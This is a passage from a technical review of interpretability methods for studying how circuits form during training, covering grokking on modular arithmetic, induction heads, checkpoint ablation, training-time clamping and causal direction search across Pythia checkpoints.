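The main objection to this experiment is that the key frequencies come from the finished network. If the network had an earlier general solution at other frequencies and later lost it, the restricted loss would be high because the experimenter had kept the wrong frequencies, and the early network would look as if it had only memorised.

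Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that networks learning modular addition contained circular representations at many frequencies, which competed during training until only a few survived. Frequencies with a strong signal and strong gradients at the start were more likely to survive. An early checkpoint may therefore contain structure that the final list of frequencies leaves out, although a circle in the embedding does not mean that the later layers could use it to add.

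Nanda and colleagues have a partial answer. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k produce the same waves. An experimenter can remove each of the 56 in turn, rather than the five that the finished network uses, and record the largest excluded loss at every checkpoint. This requires no knowledge of the finished network, and the resulting curves were broadly similar to those from removing the five. If the network had relied heavily on frequency 20 at epoch 1,000 and then dropped it, for example, this version should have revealed it.

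That deals with an early solution at one or a few strong frequencies, but not one spread weakly over many, since removing them one at a time would do little damage. Theoretical work does not rule out such a mixture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, in a simplified two-layer network with small starting weights, a neuron that starts with exactly one frequency keeps to it early in training, while the others remain negligible. The theorem does not cover neurons that start with several frequencies. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on this task does not always make it settle on one frequency.

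Still, the objection requires an early general solution that was spread over many frequencies and masked by something, since otherwise accuracy on unseen pairs would have been higher. It also requires the excluded loss to have risen smoothly for 8,000 epochs as a second general solution replaced the first. Nothing in the results suggests this, and gradual growth at the final frequencies is a simpler explanation. The case is weaker for the claim that the network had only memorised before epoch 1,400, because that claim depends on not finding a general solution in that period.

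### How far the measures carry over

The same identities would work for subtraction, with a − b in place of a + b. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on various operations modulo 97, again with 30 per cent of the pairs and a weight decay of 1. They split each trained network's logits into contributions from the key frequencies, contributions from the other frequencies, and a residual. Then they measured the loss with different parts removed.

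| What remains in the logits | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only (restricted loss) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Everything except the residual | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Everything except the other frequencies | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything except the key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

For addition, the results match the earlier experiment. Keeping only the key frequencies improves the loss, and removing them makes it much worse. For subtraction, removing the key frequencies is just as harmful, but keeping only those frequencies raises the loss to 0.71. That corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 49 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the intact network.

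The other frequencies matter in subtraction. Removing them alone makes the loss about 40 times larger, although the loss is still tiny. Most of the damage comes from removing the residual. Furuta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction network has useful information spread over all the frequencies and even in the residual.

This would mislead anyone who applied restricted loss to earlier checkpoints of a subtraction network. Restricted loss makes even the finished solution look incomplete, so it would do the same to a fully working solution hidden behind memorised answers. Experimenters need to confirm that restricted loss is low at the end of training before they draw any conclusion from a high value at the start.

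Multiplication is harder still because the embedding uses all the frequencies about equally, which leaves no short list to keep or remove. Reordering the numbers by exponent (their discrete logarithm) may help, because multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents, so multiplication becomes a kind of addition. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* that descriptions of multiplication circuits often need this reordering before the structure becomes sparse.

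The measures can also fail for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With a dropout rate of 20 per cent, the networks used eight or nine key frequencies, and the matching cosines explained only 71 to 74 per cent of the variance in the logits. These networks were about 99.6 per cent accurate on unseen pairs, so the remaining variance could include parts of the general solution as well as noise.

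### Neurons and attention heads

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for the two competing solutions in the neurons of a network trained on sparse parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s among a few relevant bits is odd or even. They divided the neurons into two largely separate subnetworks. A dense subnetwork, which generalises poorly, dominates the predictions before the transition, and a sparse one dominates afterwards. The sparse subnetwork emerges when a small group of neurons rapidly increases in norm (the overall size of their weights) while the other neurons slowly shrink.

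This supports the idea of competition, but the timing differs from modular addition, where the general solution took over gradually during a long plateau. Rapid growth at the transition is closer to a new circuit forming. The growth in norm is also a measurement rather than an intervention, and a neuron with large weights may contribute little if another neuron cancels it out.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested attention heads directly. They trained a 48-layer transformer, much deeper than the task requires, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97, and examined it at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They call these checkpoints initialisation, memorisation, emergence and generalisation. At each one they used activation patching, taking a head's output from an equation with the answer y₂ and inserting it into an equation with the answer y₁. The head's score is the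 resulting change in the logit difference:

score = (logit of y₂ − logit of y₁ after patching) − (logit of y₂ − logit of y₁ before patching)

A head with a high score carries information that shifts the output towards the other equation's answer. At step 1,000, high-scoring heads were scattered through all layers. By step 10,000, many heads in the middle layers had lost influence, and by step 100,000 the high scores were concentrated in the first 16 layers and the last 16. Zhang, Shen and colleagues then bypassed the attention heads one layer at a time. Accuracy collapsed when they bypassed early or late layers, but hardly changed when they bypassed layers 16 to 31.

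They conclude that grokking simplifies the network, which fits the cleanup phase in modular addition. The details are less certain because the main text describes 16 idle layers in the middle, while an appendix says that roughly layers 4 to 44 are silent. For example, bypassing layer 10 ruins accuracy according to the main text, but should make little difference according to the appendix.

The patching scores also don't show whether the general solution was growing or masked. At step 1,000 the network has memorised its training equations, so a head can score highly by helping to retrieve a memorised answer. Unlike excluded loss, the scores don't distinguish this from helping to calculate the answer. And with no scores between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the experiment can't show whether the influential heads settled into place before or after accuracy rose.

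### Two-step reasoning

Grokking also occurs on tasks that involve chaining facts. Suppose a network has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To output the year Barack's wife was born, it could retrieve "Michelle", which researchers call the bridge, and then look up her year of birth, or it could memorise the answer to the combined question.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) follows these two routes through training with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that measures how strongly one internal state influences another. The link from an internal state in the middle of the network, where the bridge should appear, to the final answer was very weak before grokking and grew substantially during it. The paper's explanation is that the network had been connecting the question to a memorised answer without going through the bridge.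 As in the excluded-loss result, the network already answered trained questions correctly but changed how it produced those answers. The link's growth is evidence for growth or construction of the route, because a complete route hidden behind memorised answers should have had a strong link from the beginning.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes to a rather different conclusion. He and colleagues taught 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities to transformers that reuse the same weights at successive layers. Training included every fact individually but kept 2,000 of them out of the two-step questions, to test whether the network could combine these reserved facts. To follow its reasoning, they used the logit lens, which converts the state at an intermediate layer into a predicted word as if it were the last layer. They counted the network as having found the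 bridge, the answer to the first step, if the logit lens produced it at an intermediate layer.

The network had learned its training questions by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge began to appear consistently for questions about reserved facts, but the network's final answers became reliable only after a million steps. The network therefore learned the first half of the calculation long before the second half could use it, like step A without step B in the invented network.

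He and colleagues then trained a comparison network that saw each reserved fact as both the first and the second fact in two-step questions. It needed no long delay, and within 300,000 steps every correct answer to a test question came with the right bridge in the middle layers, as in the network that had grokked. They argue that the route forms early for facts the network has practised combining, and that grokking gradually connects the other facts to it rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

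This is plausible, but the logit lens reads activations without changing them, so it cannot show that a visible bridge produces the answer. It may also miss a bridge that is present in a form the lens cannot decode. He and colleagues intervened on the training data and not on the circuit, so their evidence does not fully support their claim that the two networks follow "identical" reasoning paths. Patching the bridge in both networks and comparing the effects would be a better test. Their results also apply only to transformers with shared weights.

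He and colleagues gave a third network extra questions for the reserved facts in the second position only. Its accuracy on test questions rose late, as in grokking, but its answers were not accompanied by the correct bridge in the middle layers. It also did worse when they taught it new facts, which it memorised but couldn't combine. Two runs can therefore have similar accuracy curves but quite different mechanisms, so a late jump in accuracy is not enough to show that the expected circuit has formed.

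### Choosing a "before" checkpoint

All these experiments require a checkpoint from before the transition. Taking any checkpoint below a set threshold, such as 95 per cent accuracy on unseen examples, can select one from after the transition instead, because accuracy sometimes falls again. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and recorded their accuracy every 100 steps. Some runs dropped back below 95 per cent long after grokking.

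Truong therefore accepted only checkpoints from before a run first reached 95 per cent. In the main set of 20 runs, this rule reclassified 47 of about 6,000 recorded points, or under 1 per cent. But a single misplaced checkpoint can seriously distort the result of a study that compares one "before" with one "after". It could contain a mature circuit and still have poor accuracy, the same pattern that masking before the transition would produce.

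Longer training increases the risk. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grok modular addition or another task and then, much later in training, become substantially less accurate on unseen examples. These low-accuracy checkpoints are worth studying, but as cases where a network stopped generalising.

The first-crossing rule does not specify how far before the transition to place the earlier checkpoint, and this choice can decide the result. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, epochs 1,000 and 9,000 both came before the jump, and loss on unseen pairs was high at both. Ablation would have shown that the network relied on memorisation at epoch 1,000 and had a largely formed general circuit by epoch 9,000. A study might therefore report new construction if it used only the first checkpoint, or masking if it used only the second. Detecting gradual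 growth requires several checkpoints across the plateau.

It is also safer to choose checkpoints relative to each run's own transition than to use the same step number in every run. All five runs with the main set-up finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times. Truong left out checkpoints whose weights were still within 5 per cent of their initial overall size, since a network that has barely begun to train is of little use for studying the plateau.

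Even checkpoints that match on the usual measures may not be equivalent. Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the result with an otherwise identical continuation of the same run. The response was highly reproducible for a given checkpoint but varied between checkpoints. Truong then tried to use 15 internal measurements to find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. These seemed to improve the matches by 16.1 per cent over weight size and loss, but 30 per cent of placebo tests, which shuffled the additional information between runs, did at least as well. It is therefore safer to take the "before" and "after" checkpoints from the same run than from different runs.

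Saving enough checkpoints for this need not take much storage. Truong first trained each network without saving any weights, recording only summary measurements and a digital fingerprint of the weights. After using the rule to choose the steps, he repeated the training exactly from the same random seed, saved the weights only at those steps, and checked them against the fingerprints from the first run.

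## Induction heads: ablation at checkpoints and clamping during training

It is harder to tell which circuit produced a given improvement in a language model than in the arithmetic networks, because a language model learns many things at once while each arithmetic network learned a single task. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form just as in-context learning improved sharply. To find out whether the heads caused the improvement, they ablated attention heads in small models throughout training.

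### Measuring in-context learning

The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. The 500th token has ten times as much text before it, so a model that uses context well has a clearly negative score. The gap between the two losses was under 0.15 before the transition and about 0.4 after it. Loss is logarithmic, so a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. With a gap of 0.15, the ratio is about 1.16.

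The gap then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict the 500th token better than small ones do, but they also predict the 50th better, and most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens. A steady gap therefore doesn't mean that the mechanism behind it stays the same. In some billion-parameter models, other components later replace the early induction heads.

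The score can also mislead in ablation experiments. Ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads made in-context learning look better. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from repetition in the passage, so damaging its general knowledge leaves more tokens to be predicted from repetition. An experimenter looking for a masking computation could easily mistake one of these non-induction heads for a head that had been suppressing in-context learning.

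### Ablating heads at successive snapshots

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in twelve small models with one to six layers, half with feed-forward layers and half with only attention. They saved 200 snapshots of each model over about 10 billion tokens of training, roughly 50 million tokens apart. The transition took place between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, so some 40 snapshots cover it. The researchers zeroed one head at a time, more than 50,000 ablations in all, and measured the change in loss on 10,000 passages.

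A head can influence the output by supplying content, which reaches the output directly or through later heads that pass it on. It can also change where later heads attend. The main results come from pattern-preserving ablation, which removes only the content:

1. Run the intact model on a passage and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the same passage again with one head's output set to zero, and force all the other heads to use their saved patterns.
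3. Compare the losses from the two runs.

In a model without feed-forward layers, fixing the attention patterns makes the rest of the computation linear, apart from some rescaling, so ablating a head subtracts everything it contributed to the logits. However, ablating the earlier head in the induction circuit this way has little effect, because that head matters mainly by determining where the induction head attends, which is now fixed. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the circuit could work without the earlier head.

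From the start of the transition to the end of training, almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from the induction heads. Before the transition, these heads did not attend to the right places in repeated random sequences. This is evidence against masking, because a mature induction head would have attended to those places even if something else was overriding its output. But this attention pattern depends on both heads in the circuit, so the earlier head could already have formed.

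Olsson and colleagues also compared the effect of ablating each head with the effect of the whole transition. For 10,000 tokens from different passages, they recorded how the loss on each token changed between the start and end of the transition, and how it changed when they ablated a head. They then measured how closely the two lists of changes aligned. For induction heads the alignment was negative, meaning that ablation tended to reverse the changes in loss that occurred during the transition.

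Some predictions in this comparison got worse after the transition. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted a repeat of "Dursley", which is the kind of error an induction head should cause.

Olsson and colleagues report two exceptions, which they leave unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that developed in the second half of training was not an induction head, but the effect of ablating it also resembled a reversal of the transition. In the six-layer model with feed-forward layers, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from ablating the others.

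### Where the causal evidence stops

They rate their overall evidence as follows, according to whether induction heads produce some of a model's in-context learning or most of it.

| Models | Produce some of it | Produce most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

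Feed-forward layers weaken the case because they respond nonlinearly to a head's output. Removing a head might shift a neuron's input enough to disrupt it, even if the head carried no useful information. A neuron might also draw on two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one has little effect.

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A bigger model has more heads to ablate and each run takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than model size. These models also had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, and the number of training steps doubled from one to the next. In four of the six models, only one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls within the transition, which Olsson and colleagues place between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. With so few snapshots, two changes can easily look simultaneous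 when they are not.

Even if the changes happened at exactly the same time, there could be another explanation. The transition may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, with induction heads as only one result. Other combinations could then account for much of the improvement, particularly in large models, which have more heads to combine. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative. They also altered the architecture to shift when the transition happened, but regard this as only weak evidence about large models.

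Even in the small models, backup heads could make single ablations understate a head's importance.

### A jump from 50 per cent

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues examined this difficulty in a network small enough to train in seven minutes on a laptop. It had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Each input was an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a query image matching one of the first two. The network had to output the matching image's label. For example, if the input was "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B are images and 0 and 1 are labels, the right answer was 0.

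The images were handwritten characters from 50 classes, with one example per class, and there were five possible labels. Labels were random in every sequence, so the network could not learn which label went with which character and had to use the sequence instead.

Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a long time. Guessing among all five labels would give 20 per cent, so the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was right. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed in the second layer. The network also did well on characters and label pairs that had not appeared in training.

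Singh and colleagues tested how much the first layer contributed directly to the output. They fixed the second layer's attention patterns, and the content available for it to copy, at their values from an intact run. They then zeroed the first-layer heads' outputs, which cut only the direct route from those heads to the output. In the finished network, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent.

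At checkpoints before the jump, unlike in the finished network, cutting the direct route noticeably increased the loss, so the first-layer heads were helping. Ablating only the finished network would have missed this. Singh and colleagues suggest that these heads may have used simple rules that predict a label from the current token and one earlier token. The second layer's contribution grew during training, especially after the jump.

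The first-layer heads are still essential to the finished network, but their effect goes through the second layer. Three of them attend to the preceding token. Singh and colleagues ablated different groups of first-layer heads while preserving either the second layer's attention or the content it copies.

| First-layer heads ablated | Accuracy, attention preserved | Accuracy, content preserved |
|---|---|---|
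| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The first row shows how much the type of ablation matters. Pattern-preserving ablation makes the previous-token heads look unnecessary, but without them the second layer often attends to the wrong label. In the left-hand column, removing all eight heads did less damage than removing five, so the effects of ablation aren't additive. The previous-token heads seem to interfere with copying when the other heads are missing.

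### Heads that can replace one another

All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. Head 3 was the strongest and the first to form. Removing any other single head from the finished network barely changed accuracy, and removing head 3 left it at 98 or 99 per cent (the paper gives both figures). No single second-layer head seems to matter much, judging from these results alone.

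Singh and colleagues then kept one second-layer head at a time and removed the other seven. Head 3 alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, getting 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. Head 2 alone reached 75 per cent. Removing head 3 lowers accuracy so little because the other seven heads together can perform the task nearly as well without it.

Knocking out a single component can fail to reveal that it works, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small. Keeping only one component shows what it can do alone, but can exaggerate its role in the intact network, as Oskin's keep-only tests with zeroing did. Here, the two results together show that head 3 is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary.

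Redundancy could also distort a comparison between checkpoints. Head 3 formed first, so removing it then would probably have hurt performance substantially. As other heads formed, the same ablation would do less damage even if head 3 hadn't changed. A component's necessity score can therefore fall because other components have become able to substitute for it, which an experimenter can check by repeating the keep-one test at each checkpoint.

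The previous-token heads in the first layer are also redundant. When Singh and colleagues removed them one at a time, only one removal seemed to have a strong effect. But when they kept only one head in each layer, several pairs still worked. The best pair reached 90 per cent accuracy, and each of the three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

It is less clear why the network develops so many induction heads. When Singh and colleagues trained it from scratch with only one active second-layer head, it eventually solved the task whichever head they chose, but more slowly. The extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary. Later heads might specialise in correcting head 3's mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Two of them were good at copying the labels that head 3 copied worst. But the other heads tended to do worse than usual on the sequences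 that head 3 got wrong, which suggests that those sequences were harder.

### How smooth learning produces a jump

Singh and colleagues used clamping to study why a component took so long to develop, which ablation at checkpoints does not explain. Clamping means holding chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. If the remaining parts then learn quickly and smoothly, the lack of whatever the clamp supplies was probably delaying them.

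They illustrate the idea with three lists of numbers whose products have to match a target. A simpler version with three single numbers is easy to work through. Let the loss be

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

and start a, b and c at 0.1. Training changes each number in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss, so a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc). At the start this is about 0.01, because b and c are small. If b and c are already 1, a starts to grow at a rate of 0.9, which is 90 times faster. The table gives the training time, in arbitrary units, that the loss takes to fall.

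| Numbers clamped at 1 | Time for loss to fall by a tenth | Time for loss to fall by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| c | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| b and c | 0.05 | 1.2 |

With nothing clamped, the first tenth of the improvement takes more than three-quarters of the time, and most of the rest follows quickly. All three numbers grow from the beginning, and nothing new appears at the moment of the drop. Each number grows slowly until the others are large enough to make it useful. Clamping *b* and *c* removes the plateau, and *a* then improves fastest at the start.

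The example also shows why the same intervention gives a different result at checkpoints. Suppose the experimenter trains all three numbers normally, saves checkpoints, and sets b and c to 1 only when testing each checkpoint. The loss in these tests takes 7.3 units to halve, then only another 1.6 to reach a tenth of its starting value, so a still appears to have matured abruptly. Setting b and c to 1 during the test cannot undo their earlier effect on a, which grew slowly because they were small. If b and c stay at 1 throughout training, the loss halves after 0.35 units.

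### Clamping the induction circuit

To apply this to the real network, Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five computations. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", they are:

1. Attending to the previous token. At label 0, a first-layer head attends to the image before it, A.
2. Copying the previous token. The head writes information about A into the residual stream at label 0.
3. Routing. The second-layer head learns which parts of the stream to read. It has to take its query from the final image, its keys from what the first layer wrote, and the content it will copy from the labels.
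4. Matching. The query from the final A matches the key at label 0, so the head attends there.
5. Copying the label. The head raises the score for label 0 in the output.

They then trained the network with different computations clamped. They studied the circuit with head 3 as the only induction head, to keep it as simple as possible.

| What the clamp supplies | What remains to be learned | Loss curve |
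|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five computations | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Computation 1 | Computations 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| Computations 1 and 2 | Routing, matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Computation 5 and the routing it needs | Everything involved in attending to the right label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
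| Perfect attention to the right label | Copying the label, with its routing | Smooth decline from the start |
| Computations 1, 2 and 5, with the routing for 5 | Matching, with its routing | Much smoother decline |

Some clamps are straightforward. For example, the experimenters supplied perfect attention by forcing head 3 to put all its attention on the right label. Clamping computations 1 and 2 took two passes through the network. In the first pass, the second layer received the previous token at each label, so "A 0 B 1 A" became "A A 0 B A", and the experimenters saved the resulting attention patterns. In the second pass, they used those patterns with the original sequence, so that the head could copy the actual labels.

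From these curves, Singh and colleagues group the computations into three subcircuits:

- The first-layer subcircuit attends to the previous token and copies it forward (computations 1 and 2).
- The matching subcircuit reads queries and keys from the right places and compares them (part of 3, and all of 4).
- The copying subcircuit reads the label and writes it to the output (the rest of 3, and all of 5).

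Earlier researchers focused on the first two and often assumed copying was easy. The clamped runs suggest that the need to learn copying also delayed the others. When the clamp supplied copying, the remaining drop took about a quarter as long.

The evidence for smooth learning is stronger for copying and matching than for the first layer. None of the runs left only the first-layer subcircuit to learn, so its smoothness is inferred from the toy model. Still, the results support the idea that components speed up each other's learning, which Nanda and colleagues could only suggest to explain the acceleration in grokking.

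The division into subcircuits also explains some differences in timing. Increasing the number of either image classes or labels delayed the jump in the full network. With the other subcircuits clamped, more classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. This makes sense because more classes require finer distinctions between images, and more labels require more precise copying. Clamping only the first layer would have hidden this difference, because the network learned matching and copying together more slowly in both cases. Most of these results held for other random starting weights, though the network sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

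### What clamping adds, and what it costs

Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model cannot show that the ability arose because the circuit formed. Ablating the head at every checkpoint would show when the model came to depend on it, but each test would still examine a network whose parts had developed together. Clamping during training changes the conditions under which the parts develop, so it can show whether supplying one part earlier makes another develop sooner.

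Singh and colleagues compared interventions at checkpoints with clamping during training. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they replaced the attention of either head 3 or a previous-token head with perfect attention and measured the remaining loss. These tests correctly indicated that copying was easier to learn than the combination of computations 2 to 5, but both appeared to develop abruptly. Only clamping throughout training showed that copying could develop smoothly on its own.

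A limitation of clamping is that it changes the training run. The copying subcircuit in the ordinary network never trained with perfect attention, so its smooth curve in the clamped run shows how copying can develop, but not how it developed in the ordinary network. The first-layer clamp also made the task slightly easier, because it separated information that would normally overlap in the residual stream.

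A clamp can lead the network to a different solution. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues fixed a second-layer head so that it attended only to the wrong label. The network still learned smoothly, but it did so by copying both labels from the sequence and then subtracting the wrong one, a method that did not arise in ordinary training with five labels. A smooth curve in a clamped run therefore does not by itself show that the network is learning the same circuit as in ordinary training.

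Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token had little effect on learning, but forcing all eight to do so slowed it severely, probably because this kept some of them from helping with copying.

Clamping weights instead of activations introduces another problem, because the clamped layer may not be compatible with the layer being trained. Singh and colleagues gave a new network the finished first layer from an earlier run and trained only its second layer. The new network learned much faster if the earlier run had started from the same random weights as it did. A first layer that started from different weights performed the same function but stored its results in different parts of the residual stream, where the second layer was not set up to read them.

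Forcing an ideal attention pattern on an induction head in a language model may also leave out a good part of what the head normally does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested such patterns in fully trained two-layer language models and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference between the intact model and one without the head. For an induction head, a simple pattern based on exact matches recovered only about 65 per cent, and adding matches of two tokens raised this to about 75 per cent.

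Checkpoint tests require only saved weights, whereas clamping requires the training data and a new training run for every combination of clamps. For large language models, the training data is often not public even when the weights are. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped run takes about three times as much compute per iteration as a checkpoint test. It can take less compute overall if the remaining parts learn quickly, as they did here.

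### Several circuits in succession

In the image-labelling task, the right answer always appears in the sequence. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which the model can't copy the answer. For example, a model given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:" has to work out that the examples are about capitals and then recall Rome, which is not in the prompt. The experiment used artificial items and labels in three tasks, each pairing the same 64 classes of item with labels in a different way. The network received four examples from one task and then had to label an item that was not among them.

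A two-layer attention network with a small classifier on top learned this in three stages, and its attention patterns changed at each one.

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40% | Attends to the query item | Attends to the query item | The query item only |
| About 75% | Attends to the example labels | Attends to the query item | The query item and the labels |
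| 100% | Combines each example item with its label | Attends to the combined examples | Everything |

In the first stage, the network ignores the examples and can label little more than a third of items correctly, because each item has a different label in each of the three tasks. More surprisingly, using only the labels in the examples, and not the items they belong to, raises accuracy to about 75 per cent.

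Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler version that has two tasks, equal numbers of classes and labels, and no repeats. The query item then has two possible labels, one from each task. If one of these labels appears among the examples, it belongs to another item in the current task, so the other label must be right. With four examples and K classes, the chance of this is 4/(K − 1). With nine classes, the network can rule out the wrong label half the time and has to guess the other half, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. Measured accuracy closely matched the theory for different numbers of classes.

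This complicates the choice of a "before" checkpoint. Just before the final jump, the network already has a working circuit, but not the one it will use afterwards. The first-layer head belongs to both circuits, so ablating it would probably lower accuracy on either side of the jump, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the final circuit had been partly working all along. Looking at what the head attends to would correct this mistake. But the attention measurements that Minegishi and colleagues use to track the stages don't show how much the answer depends on each pattern, so ablation and attention measurements are best used together.

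In versions trained with several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads could develop different circuits in parallel. The attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly. An experimenter who looks for transitions only where accuracy jumps can therefore miss sudden changes in the underlying circuits.

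## Interventions across the pretraining of language models

Downloading a large language model's released checkpoints and intervening on each one takes less compute than clamping. Researchers often use Pythia, a family of models whose smallest member has 14 million parameters and whose largest has 12 billion. Every model in the family read the same training text in the same sequence. Because the weights change between checkpoints, the experimenter has to decide how to find the same function at each one.

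### Learning a causal direction at each checkpoint

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) has 29 tasks built from pairs of grammatical sentences that need different next words, and it follows two of the tasks through the training of Pythia-1B. One is about negative polarity items, words such as "any" that usually need a negative context. After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the model should prefer "any" to "some", but if "The" replaces "No", it should prefer "some". The other task is about filler-gap dependencies, in which a question word leaves a gap later in the sentence. "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" needs a word such as "him". If "who" replaces "that", the sentence can end there, because "who" stands for the helper.

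Ordinary activation patching would overwrite the whole residual stream at some position. Arora and colleagues instead changed it along a single direction, which limits what the patch can carry over from the other sentence. Let b be the stream in the base sentence, s the stream at the same place in the source sentence, and a a direction of length 1. Then

patched stream = b + (s·a − b·a) a

The dot product s·a measures how far s extends along a. For example, in a stream of two numbers with a = (0.6, 0.8), base b = (1, 2) and source s = (3, 1), b·a is 2.2 and s·a is 2.6. The patch therefore adds 0.4a to b, which gives (1.24, 2.32). The result has the source's value along a and otherwise matches the base.

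A procedure called distributed alignment search finds the direction by training it:

1. Choose a layer and a position in the sentence, and start from a random direction.
2. Freeze the model's own weights.
3. Patch along the direction in 400 training pairs, adjusting it so that the source sentence's next word becomes more probable after the base sentence.
4. Measure the effect of the finished direction on 100 new pairs.

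Arora and colleagues did this for every layer and every part of the sentence at each checkpoint they studied. Their score measures how far the patch moves the logit difference from the base sentence's word towards the source sentence's word, so zero means the patch had no effect.

In the finished model, the information that the subject is negative moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones, where the model uses it to predict "any". At step 1,000, patching had an effect at the opening word in almost every layer and at the main verb, as if the information went directly from one to the other. By step 2,000, "has" mattered in the middle layers and the opening word mattered only in the early ones. By step 3,000, the route also included "that".

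The filler-gap mechanism took longer to develop. At step 2,000 it involved "that" or "who", the following "the", and the last word of the prompt. The main verb became part of it only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both mechanisms in discrete stages.

### How much of the staging survives

The search itself is one reason for doubt, because it adjusts the direction according to the model's output. It can therefore find a direction that makes the model output the desired word even when the model has no mechanism for the task. The search found effects in Pythia-1B before any training.

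To estimate how much this matters, Arora and colleagues ran control tasks in which the patch had to produce the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" in place of the real answers. They compared the search with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart from the activations alone, without access to the model's output. On the finished Pythia-1B, averaged over all 29 tasks, the learned directions had an effect of 10.74 and the probe's directions had an effect of 3.66. After an adjustment for the control tasks, the scores were 3.34 and 4.24. (An adjusted score can be the higher one if a patch moves the control words the wrong way.)

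The results for the earlier checkpoints don't include this adjustment, so an effect at step 1,000 is poor evidence that the mechanism already existed. The changes in location are more convincing, because both methods largely agree on which positions matter most in each layer, and it is hard to see why an overly flexible search would favour "has" at step 2,000 but not at step 1,000.

The spacing of the checkpoints is a more serious problem for the claim of discrete stages. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so each change in the route for "any" happened between one available checkpoint and the next. A change that took 900 steps and one that took ten would give the same results. The checkpoints still show the order of the changes, but not that they were abrupt, except in the loose sense that they took up a small part of a run of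 143,000 steps. The later change in the filler-gap mechanism would be easier to check, because there are public checkpoints every 1,000 steps around step 10,000.

It is also unclear whether the early, direct route disappeared or became redundant. Swapping information in at "has" shows that the later network can use information at that position. Testing whether it still has another route would require blocking the information at "has" and "that" and checking whether the model still gives "any" the higher probability.

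### New facts in a trained model

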